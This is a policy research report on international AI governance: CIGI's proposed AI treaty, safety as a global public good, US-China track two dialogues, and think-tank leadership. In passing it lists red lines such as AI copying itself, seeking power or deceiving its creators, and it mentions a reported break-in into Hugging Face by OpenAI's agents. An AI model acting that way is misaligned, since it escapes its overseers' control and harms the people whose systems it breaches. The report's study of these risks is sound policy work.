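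CIGI's convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and give all countries a say in the largest decisions. States could add protocols on subjects such as access to AI tools, military use and machine persuasion. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with safety, because the possible harm is enormous, it might come within a few years, and every state has an interest in preventing it. The safety protocol would sort AI systems by risk.

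| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate controls exist |

Five bodies would run this system. A council of governments would set the limits and decide on sanctions. A scientific commission would advise it on how dangerous each type of AI system is. An agency would write the licensing standards and check that states enforce them. The joint laboratory would do the work that no company may do alone, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

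The restrictions would tighten or loosen depending on how quickly AI advanced and how well researchers could control it. If researchers learned to control AI reliably and progress slowed, almost all systems would fall into the two lower categories. If capabilities grew quickly but researchers' ability to control AI did not, even the joint laboratory would have to stop short of building the most powerful model it could.

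CIGI's researchers proposed reaching agreement by refining a model text with governments and other interested groups, testing it against difficult scenarios, and then taking it to the UN and the AI summits. A core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere, because one country outside it could endanger the rest.

The scheme depends on measurements that nobody can yet make well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the accepted chance of severe damage to a reactor core is typically below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of experience with pumps, valves and operators. No comparable record exists for an AI more capable than any before it. When scientists disagree, CIGI's researchers propose that regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, a rule that could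 put most frontier models in the joint laboratory.

The United States and China would also have to give that laboratory their most advanced work, though each fears that the other would cheat. A single laboratory would end the commercial race, but it would give whoever controlled it extraordinary power. CIGI proposes a protocol against such concentrations of power, but it might come years after the laboratory.

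Climate agreements are a discouraging precedent for acting quickly. The first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect 13 years after states adopted the climate convention, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs "arguably unprecedented" cooperation, and they want it in much less time.

The Council of Europe opened a treaty with a similar name, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024 after about two years of talks, according to the Berlin think tank GPPi. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each country can decide how to apply it to private companies. It does not set up a joint laboratory or ban dangerous systems. Its negotiators began before CIGI published anything on the subject, so they did not take the idea from CIGI.

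The visible response to CIGI's plan has come from other researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the plan alongside competing proposals and recommended a different treaty that would take effect only under specified conditions.

### Safety as a public good

Treaty negotiators also have to explain why a country should pay for safety measures that protect everyone else. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) answer this using the economic concept of a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are examples. A low risk of AI catastrophe would be another, since a country that did nothing to reduce the risk would be as safe as one that spent billions.

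Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A company bears the full cost of testing its model for another month, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Governments are also tempted to let others pay, and they worry that a rival will do the same and spend the savings on more powerful AI.

The 16 co-authors include Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, two from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and others from universities in China and Dubai. They state that not every author agrees with every point. Their most useful contribution is to separate the kinds of effort that safety requires:

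- Common testing standards need contributions from many countries, as the campaign to protect the ozone layer did, or developers may move to places with looser rules.
- Basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the weakest country, as with disease control.
- A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would need to happen only once, so a few rich countries could pay for it and share the result.

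The breakthrough is politically the easiest of these, because a large power might fund it out of self-interest. Monitoring is the hardest, because it requires helping countries that have few specialists and other priorities. Many of their governments remember climate talks in which richer states, which had caused most of the problem, asked everyone to accept limits. They may suspect that AI safety rules would slow their development too.

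Calling safety a shared responsibility could also make the leading companies less accountable. A few developers create most of the danger, and demanding action from them is easier than demanding it from humanity in general. Blomquist and colleagues accept this point and suggest building up from national and regional rules, as happened with aviation and nuclear power, so that someone is accountable at each level.

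### When safety research makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues call their hardest problem the "safety-capability paradox". Governments should share safety knowledge widely if it is a public good, but some of that knowledge also helps people build more powerful systems. For example, researchers developed the method of training a language model on human judgements of its answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

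Countries can share some safety work with little risk, and Blomquist and colleagues list procedures for responding to incidents, shutdown mechanisms, and tools that detect harmful content as examples. Research on making AI reliable or on supervising systems more capable than people is much harder to separate from work that makes AI more capable, because a more reliable model is also more useful. A company can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary improvements as safety research.

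Safety research is difficult to separate from capability research, even in their own classification. They cite research into how models work internally as safety work that may make AI more powerful, but later list it among the work that countries might separate from capability. Evaluation methods are also on both lists. They suggest sharing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or publishing the general method without the technical details. Both would help, though a government that distrusts its rival will probably distrust the intermediary too.

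### Adopted, coincidental or ignored

An institute can claim that decision-makers adopted its idea if they did something specific that it proposed and probably would not have done so otherwise. If they were already moving in the same direction, the idea only coincided with policy. If none of them acted on the idea, they ignored it.

Carnegie's 2023 proposal for a scientific panel coincided with similar official efforts. Sunak announced his version six days after Carnegie published the proposal, far too soon for the proposal to have caused it, and the UN's advisory body was already in place. The basic idea was also older, as France and Canada had announced plans for an international panel on AI in 2018. The 2024 paper is a better test of influence because its advice was more specific. The UN did not adopt its central recommendation, that governments should help to write the report. The yearly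 British-led report continued, but Britain had its own reasons to keep a project it had started.

Companies adopted if-then commitments, and California gave them some legal force. Carnegie deserves only a small share of the credit, because Karnofsky had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop the idea in 2023, before he came to Carnegie, and the first company policies appeared that year. At Carnegie, he explained to diplomats and officials what companies had already begun. RAND has a stronger claim to credit for the part that covers protecting model weights. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both built its guidelines into their policies, and such a specific borrowing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 shows that a company can reverse commitments it made voluntarily.

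Governments have so far ignored CIGI's framework convention. Its most important provisions would require rival states to give up control over their most advanced technology, whereas a company could adopt an if-then commitment on its own. The plan could still become useful after a disaster, when governments might look for an existing draft.

Scientists were already calling AI safety a global public good when Blomquist and colleagues published their paper making that argument. Chinese and Western researchers who met in Venice in September 2024, a meeting described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, had adopted the phrase six months earlier. Blomquist and colleagues' paper recommends further research but no particular policy, so it gave governments little to adopt or reject.

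## What do unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts achieve?

The scientists who met in Venice were taking part in a track two dialogue, in which well-connected people from different countries talk without officially representing their governments. Official negotiations are called track one. Brookings, Carnegie and other institutes hold track two talks on AI with Chinese experts, and some participants say these talks helped the American and Chinese governments reach agreements.

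### How track two works

Typically, an institute in each country picks a small delegation of former officials, retired officers, scholars and technical specialists. The delegations meet in private, often in a third country, and usually agree not to quote one another. A participant can then try out an idea that a serving official could not mention without seeming to offer a concession.

R. David Edelman, a former American official, has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said that governments keep "total deniability" about the experts' ideas and can adopt some of them or none. He also said that officials rarely have time to study a problem at such length, so they rely on outsiders to do it.

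The organisers publish only part of what they discuss, such as a joint statement or a list of agreed terms. The rest can reach officials through private briefings, or through participants who later take government jobs. Former officials also join the talks. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that he had led the American delegation in Brookings's talks for a couple of years. Some of the Chinese scientists in these talks also advise their government.

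### The nuclear precedent

The best-known track two talks are the Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Emanuel Adler argued in "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992) that a network of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government of it, and then passed it to the Soviet Union. In his view, the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles grew from their ideas.

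The theory, which was not obvious, was that each side would be safer if both stayed vulnerable to missiles. A country with good missile defences might feel safe enough to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

Adler based his argument on how the idea spread. American experts developed it around 1960, in seminars and at institutes such as RAND, and President Kennedy brought several of them into government. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow. Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when American leaders made it to him in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

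The main objection is that both governments had their own reasons to limit missile defences. The defences were expensive and worked badly, and the American programme survived a Senate vote in 1969 by the narrowest possible margin. By then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, so it could accept limits without staying permanently behind. It also had reason to fear a race in defensive technology that the United States might win.

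Adler accepted that politicians choose the ideas that suit them, and did not claim that experts succeed alone. The experts probably did more to shape the treaty than to create the wish for one. If the same holds for AI, experts' influence should appear in specific provisions that they devised before officials did, rather than in a general agreement that AI is dangerous.

### Two dialogues on AI

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their talks on AI and national security in October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) started four years later. They bring together scientists who worry about losing control of AI, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum helps to run them.

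| | Brookings and Tsinghua | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Military AI and national security | Extreme risks from advanced AI |
| Participants | Former officials, security scholars, technology specialists | Senior AI scientists, with some people from industry and policy |
| Meetings | 14 rounds by June 2026 | Oxford 2023, Beijing and Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 |
| Publications | Project reports and three reports on terminology | Joint statements |
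| Known funders | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Open Philanthropy, through grants to the Safe AI Forum |

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from April 2024, reports that the two teams had by then agreed that weapons that use AI should obey the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that humans must make, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

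The teams also found that they needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They set the two governments' published definitions side by side and did not try to negotiate a compromise. China's 2018 definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons covered only those that, among other conditions, nobody could switch off once launched. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets without further human action. The two governments could therefore agree to ban "autonomous weapons" and mean very different things.

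*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by the CISS scholars Xiao and Zhu, says that the discussions advanced haltingly between 2019 and 2024 as strategic differences grew, and that the two countries might agree more easily on social questions than on military ones. Ryan Hass of Brookings recalled meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

IDAIS has made more ambitious demands. Scientists at its Beijing meeting in March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, or deceiving its creators. In Venice six months later, the scientists said that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. According to Noema, countries could enforce the standards by refusing market access to those who did not comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement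 on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency plans and independent research into how to verify safety claims.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* dates the Shanghai meeting to 22–25 July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined a call there for cooperation against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. We found no record of a 2026 meeting. Brookings and Tsinghua have remained active, and Edelman appeared with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, at a United Nations conference in Geneva in mid-2026.

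Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy. Neither named funder of the Brookings series is known mainly for concern about AI catastrophe. The security dialogue therefore does not seem to have depended on the donors who paid for most research on that subject, though those donors did support the scientists' dialogue.

### How the concern entered Chinese policy

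Matt Sheehan of Carnegie has tried to establish how far Chinese leaders share the scientists' fears. This is partly a problem of translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a runaway system, hackers, or a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics. To work out the meaning, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) he looks at who wrote each document, what else it covers, and how officials explained it afterwards.

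In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to keep improving itself would bring catastrophe unless people took precautions. Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. That September, an expert committee at the science ministry, chaired by the policy scholar Lan Xue, published ethical norms under which humans should always keep control of AI. But China's first AI-specific regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and mostly concerned online content.

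After the release of ChatGPT, the warnings became more frequent and came from more prominent people. In October 2023, Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, wrote a paper with Xue, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that mentioned human extinction. The same month, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the demand for human control.

Sheehan gives most weight to a Communist Party plan from July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI safety. Because the plan lists AI after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covers AI-generated content elsewhere, he infers that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, not political speech. The party's own explanations were less clear. One discussed jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* came closer to describing the dangers of frontier models.

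Sheehan concluded that serious concern had spread from leading scientists to top policymakers, but that it was unclear which risks the policymakers had in mind or what they would do. He also thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about those risks.

Later evidence mostly supports Sheehan. Two weeks after his article, a Chinese standards committee published a non-binding framework that included the risk of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Sheehan had also suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Scott Singer of Carnegie and two co-authors found that it was a coalition of existing bodies that mainly represented China abroad, so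 it was a weaker signal than a new state laboratory would have been. In May 2026, according to aisafetychina, the *People's Daily* described AI safety risks as a challenge that China and the United States share.

IDAIS can take only limited credit, because Gao's paper came out two years before its first meeting and Yao had been raising AI safety in talks since about 2020. Like many of the grants for AI research, the dialogue brought together people who already held a view. Speaking alongside famous foreign scientists may still have given them more standing at home. That could matter in China, where Sheehan says academics influence AI policy more than company executives do.

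Peng Zhang, the head of the AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged Zhipu to sign, although a company that wants customers abroad had other reasons to do so.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on this principle among the achievements of Brookings' talks with Tsinghua. The experts in those talks had published the principle seven months before the presidents agreed to it, so they may have influenced the presidents' agreement.

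But the American government did not need the experts to persuade it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions, and by May 2024 American officials were publicly urging China and Russia to do the same. It is less clear why China agreed. Chinese participants may have reported that the Americans were sincere, or that the promise would require China to give up little. There is no public evidence that they did, and Xi had already endorsed human control of AI in general.

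Almost five years of unofficial talks did not secure a common agenda for the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. This counts against any strong claim about what the dialogue has achieved. Brookings had published a list of suitable topics a month earlier, including military escalation, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous pathogens. Yet Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what it was for.

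Chinese participants describe a more modest role for these talks. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS calls track two a "supplementary channel" that builds agreement among experts for officials to use later.

The 2024 understanding has no means of verification. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who launched them because of a false warning from an AI system would not violate it. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants experts to break a launch down into steps and work out where AI would be most dangerous. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. Britain and France promised this in 2022, so Russia is the difficult case.

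### The dialogue announced in September 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

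Bessent and the American trade representative met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to a Ukrainian report, LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and Beijing confirmed both. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

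The incident channel is a better test of influence than the nuclear principle because it is more specific. Before the May summit, Xiao wrote an essay asking for stronger communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of how to test models. The governments then created the channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

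The close resemblance has other possible explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so officials could easily have thought of an incident channel themselves. Bessent says the Americans proposed it, whereas Xiao is Chinese. The proposal also did not come through the security officials whom track two organisers usually try to reach. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the New York discussion within the two countries' trade talks. China-US Focus had earlier credited track two with laying "an important foundation" for official dialogue, but that is hard to prove. At most, the experts helped keep the idea under discussion while officials were not meeting.

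Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

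The dialogue was due to meet again in November. No report of a separate session has turned up, so the presidents' conversation may have replaced it.

### What sceptics doubt

Hass said he had met scepticism about track two both inside government and since leaving it. Sceptics often doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. The participants work at universities and institutes under Communist Party control, and contradicting their leaders in front of foreigners could damage their careers. The CISS essays lend this doubt some support, since Xiao praises Beijing's openness and says that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". Participants may be franker in private, though outsiders cannot check this.

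The organisers see the Chinese experts' closeness to their government as partly an advantage. A scholar who only repeats Beijing's position still helps Americans understand it, and one with good connections can take the Americans' response back to China. Beijing can also be franker than sceptics expect. Edelman thought it important that Beijing had acknowledged that the technology was moving too fast for its own government to keep up.

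The talks could also help each side's intelligence services. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that participants might unintentionally reveal what their country's AI can do in areas that governments keep secret, such as cyberattacks. Working from published material, as the glossary teams did, reduces this risk. But it also prevents the experts from discussing in detail the newest military systems, which are the most likely to cause a crisis.

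Some sceptics fear that Beijing uses dialogue to delay American restrictions while it catches up. The talks do not appear to have had that effect so far. The United States introduced its main chip controls in 2022, three years after the Brookings series began, and tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It seems more likely that both governments use the talks to put off each other's demands for something firmer. Experts can keep meeting while the official dialogue on AI is stalled, as it was for more than two years after May 2024.

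Brookings says its dialogue depends on "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Edelman accepts that unofficial talks can never have more access than official ones and hopes only that they offer better ideas. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese experts could write such scenarios without access to secrets, and officials could use them to decide which military actions need a human's approval.

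## How much does the head of an institute decide?

Carnegie and RAND both expanded their work on AI risk under presidents who took the subject seriously. The presidents may deserve some of the credit, since both could influence their institute's agenda, but they worked under tighter limits than most company heads do.

| Power or limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Power to appoint | Under Matheny, RAND promoted the head of the division that covers AI to set its research priorities |
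| Power to open units | Under Cuéllar, Carnegie opened an office in Palo Alto |
| Power over free money | Matheny divided Open Philanthropy's gifts between AI, China and RAND's graduate school |
| Power to invite | Carnegie gave Holden Karnofsky a base for nine months |
| Public voice | Both presidents signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety |
| Limit: trustees | Carnegie's board formed a committee of its own members to choose Cuéllar's successor |
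| Limit: restricted grants | Open Philanthropy's two AI grants to Carnegie could pay only for Matt Sheehan's research |
| Limit: government clients | Federal agencies supply about nine-tenths of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants |
| Limit: scholars' independence | Most RAND researchers choose which projects to join |

Appointments probably matter most. Matheny quoted the saying "personnel is policy" to Schneider, and thought that a project's success depends mostly on the people working on it. He was wary of reorganising RAND because doing so affects about 2,000 people and is hard to undo. RAND's researchers compete for places on one another's projects, and the leader of one project may work for a member of that team on the next. So a president can fund a project on AI but cannot easily order the best people to join it.

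RAND's government clients also change slowly. Matheny said most of their questions come from career civil servants, who may have spent 20 years on the same problems and who stay when the administration changes. That helps RAND survive elections, but it also makes RAND slower to take up new subjects.

These limits hold a president back much more when cutting work than when adding it. Cutting nuclear policy work to pay for AI specialists would mean a fight with the scholars who would lose their posts and the donors who funded them. Nearly everything Cuéllar and Matheny visibly did for AI was an addition.

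### Why the timing proves little

Cuéllar took over Carnegie about a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Matheny took over RAND four months before it. After the release, the presidents' interests and public alarm both encouraged work on AI. An institute whose head had no interest in AI would probably have published more about it in 2023 too. The months before the release are therefore better evidence of a president's influence than the years after. In those months, Sheehan won his first AI grant at Carnegie, and Matheny made preventing technological disaster a priority at RAND, though his main example was viruses.

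It is also hard to tell how much a president decides because trustees may choose one who will make a change they already want. Carnegie's trustees could see Cuéllar's interest in AI when they hired him. He had organised classes on the subject several years earlier, according to Anthropic, and Social Science Space's *'Tino' Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026) notes that he had ties to Stanford's institute for AI while he was a judge. RAND's trustees knew that Matheny had founded CSET. If either board wanted more work on AI, it made the important decision and the president carried it out. But a board might also hire a respected judge or intelligence official for reasons unrelated to AI. Only the trustees' private deliberations could show which happened.

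The head of an institute can easily get too much credit for a change in its priorities. Suppose an institute appoints a new head, and over the next few years the share of its publications that deal with AI risk grows faster than at similar institutes.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute with the new head | 2% | 10% | +8 points |
| Average of similar institutes | 2% | 7% | +5 points |
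| Difference in change | | | 3 points |

The similar institutes gained 5 points, which is the best guess at what this one would have gained anyway. That leaves at most 3 of its 8 points to be explained by its own circumstances, and the new head is only one of these. A new donor may have appeared at the same time, or an AI company may have opened an office nearby.

Three percentage points can also be very few papers. If the institute publishes 200 items a year, the difference is six items, which one energetic fellow could write. The average also doesn't show how much the other institutes differed. If their shares ended up between 3% and 12%, a share of 10% is not unusual.

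The 3 points are a maximum only if the head had no influence on the other institutes. If the head helped persuade them to take up AI, some of their 5 points are also due to the head. Cuéllar and Matheny could plausibly have had such influence. Matheny had founded CSET, and in January 2026 Cuéllar chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which has funded policy research elsewhere, including at CSET. Carnegie and RAND are also poor comparisons for each other, since both had presidents interested in AI. Institutes whose heads had no such interest would be better comparisons, although they may also have had different donors and staff.

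### What research on other leaders has found

Economists have the same difficulty with company managers. When a company makes many acquisitions, the cause may be the manager or the company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, separated the two by following top managers who moved between large American companies. If acquisitions increase wherever a manager goes, the manager is the more likely cause.

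One study covered slightly over 500 managers across about 600 companies, with data from 1969 to 1999. Lasting differences between companies, the year, and characteristics such as size explained about 72% of the variation in companies' return on assets, and adding an effect for each manager raised the figure to about 77%. For the number of acquisitions, the figure rose from about 25% to 36%. So managers seem to matter a good deal for some decisions, though the company they work for usually matters more. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the same design and found that managers also help to explain how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market.

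Matheny comes closest to being such a manager. He ran CSET and then RAND, and RAND's work on AI and security grew after he arrived. But Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both institutes, so its funding may also explain the growth, and he is only one case.

Following managers from job to job has a further problem, because boards do not hire at random. A board that wants acquisitions looks for a manager who is known for them. In "Managers with and without Style" (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce separated changes of chief executive by cause. They found no unusually large changes in policy after departures unrelated to the company's policies, such as those caused by death or illness, but did find them after other departures. This suggests that companies change course mainly when their boards want them to, although a board may still need a particular kind of manager to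 make the change.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken also used deaths to study the effect of national leaders, in "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005). They compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so if growth changes unusually afterwards, the leaders probably mattered. Jones and Olken estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in the quality of a leader (roughly, the gap between an average leader and one better than five-sixths of leaders) changes annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. They found this effect in autocracies but no clear effect in democracies, where legislatures and courts restrain the leader.

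These numbers don't apply to policy institutes, which have no equivalent of return on assets and are too few, with too few presidents each, for statistics of this kind. The finding about restraints probably does apply. The president of RAND or Carnegie is more like an elected leader than an autocrat over most of the budget, but a discretionary gift comes with few of the usual restraints. A president should therefore have a large effect on a new subject funded by such gifts, and little effect on the rest. RAND fits this fairly well, since the gifts paid for new work on AI while federal sponsors continued to ask their own questions.

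*Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theory of why a leader's background might matter so much. Managers have limited attention, and in a complex environment they allocate it in ways that magnify small differences in what they know. Two companies run by slightly different people can therefore behave very differently. In a simpler environment, managers' choices about where to direct their attention even out those differences. An institute that covers wars, trade, climate and technology at once is presumably a complex environment. A president who knows a little more about AI than about the Sahel will find it easier to judge a draft on AI, talk to a donor about it and spot a good recruit. The theory is about companies, though, and nobody seems to have tested it on policy institutes.

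### CSET after Matheny

Matheny left CSET in March 2021 because a new president had taken office and the White House wanted to hire him. The timing had little to do with how CSET's research was going, so his departure is a better test than most of how much the head of an institute decides. Jones and Olken used leaders' deaths for the same reason.

His successor, Dewey Murdick, had run CSET's data science team, and the agenda changed little. CSET went on studying chips, skilled workers, cybersecurity and Chinese technology. It also did more with data, and in 2022 it launched the Emerging Technology Observatory, a collection of public research tools that later included AGORA.

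The dangers of frontier AI became more prominent in 2023. That July, CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on how to anticipate and manage them, and in October Helen Toner, Jessica Ji, John Bansemer and colleagues published its conclusions as *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*. By then Matheny had left CSET more than two years earlier and ChatGPT was less than a year old, so events explain the timing better than his leadership does. But CSET did have earlier work to build on, since Toner had co-written its primers on AI safety in 2021.

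CSET kept its agenda after its founder, Matheny, left, but it also kept its funding and much of its senior staff. Open Philanthropy increased its support five months after he left, and Toner stayed. When Murdick stepped down in 2025, Toner became interim executive director, so CSET again chose someone who already shared its approach. A head seems to be replaceable once an institute has a committed donor and a settled staff. Matheny probably influenced CSET most before it opened, because much of Open Philanthropy's case for the original grant rested on him.

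RAND has not yet faced this test. Matheny was still its president in April 2026, when RAND (2026) announced three new trustees, including Victoria Coleman, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who once ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. As the board changes during his presidency, fewer of the trustees who chose Matheny will remain to choose his successor.

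### Carnegie's new president

On 15 January 2026 Carnegie announced that Cuéllar would step down in July, after nearly five years. He planned to return to Stanford to lead a research centre for the social sciences and a scholarship programme. Carnegie reported that its board chair, Jane Hartley, had praised the ideas the institute developed under him on issues "from AI to nuclear deterrence". Hartley led the search for his successor.

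By August, Cuéllar's plans had changed. Anthropic made him its first head of global affairs, responsible for relations with the American and other governments. He had joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January, but according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he gave up that place and now reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her husband, Karnofsky, had moved from Carnegie to Anthropic 19 months earlier.

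The move will strengthen suspicions that Carnegie was too close to the company. No public evidence suggests that Cuéllar was discussing the job while he ran Carnegie, and his announced plans suggest that he was not. His departure is useful for measuring a president's influence, because Carnegie has lost the person with the most authority to favour work on AI, while Sheehan, Scott Singer and their colleagues have stayed.

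The Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines as its next president on 11 June. In the announcement, Haines described a world facing "rapid technological change, intensifying conflicts, and institutions struggling to respond", and Hartley praised Haines's intellectual depth and moral purpose. Neither mentioned AI. Hartley also did not mention it in a separate letter, Carnegie Endowment's *Our President*, where she wrote that the trustees looked forward to Haines's "vision taking shape in the months and years ahead".

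Haines has a degree in physics but made her career in law and intelligence. She had been a treaty lawyer at the State Department, deputy director of the CIA and Director of National Intelligence. At the time of the announcement, she was studying the ethics of national security decisions at Oxford. If the trustees had seen AI as Carnegie's leading concern, they would probably have said so when they introduced her, although such announcements are seldom specific. Hartley's letter reads more like an invitation to set priorities than an instruction to continue or drop any of Cuéllar's.

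Carnegie's scholars kept writing about AI in the gap between the two presidents. In *Mission over Model*, published on 5 August, Baer (2026) considered how the technology might change Carnegie's work. He wrote that several colleagues were studying its effects on subjects including trade, regulation, security and economic development. His list did not single out catastrophic risk. Leicht and Singer (2026) published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* on 15 September, three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

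Haines started on 28 September. Two days later, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott 2026) argued that Trump's summit with Xi might come to look like "a fatal blunder". Haines can hardly have prompted the article so soon after she arrived. It was also published by Carnegie's American Statecraft programme, not the technology programme, which had produced most of Carnegie's writing on frontier AI. This is a small sign that concern about AI safety has spread within Carnegie, since a single commentary takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to writing another.

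No statement or decision by Haines on AI had turned up by 20 November. That day DiMolfetta (2026), in *Carnegie Endowment discloses breach exposing contact and donor information*, reported an intrusion at the company that handles Carnegie's online donations. Haines had then been in office for less than eight weeks. Her silence on AI doesn't mean much, because a new president usually has to get to know the staff and the budget before making changes.

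### What to watch until late 2028

The first useful date is the spring of 2027, when Sheehan's second grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is due to run out. If Coefficient Giving renews it, outsiders will learn what the donor wants but little about Carnegie. They would learn much more about Carnegie if Coefficient Giving declined and Carnegie continued the project with its own unrestricted money. They would learn nearly as much if the support came from a donor who lets Carnegie choose the subject.

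AI companies and governments are likely to keep recruiting people like Singer and Sheehan. When one of them leaves, Carnegie can hire another specialist on frontier AI or give the post to someone who works on semiconductors or the Gulf. If it hired an AI specialist once, that might be luck or loyalty to the departing colleague. Those explanations would be much less plausible if it did so two or three times in a row under a president who did not build the team.

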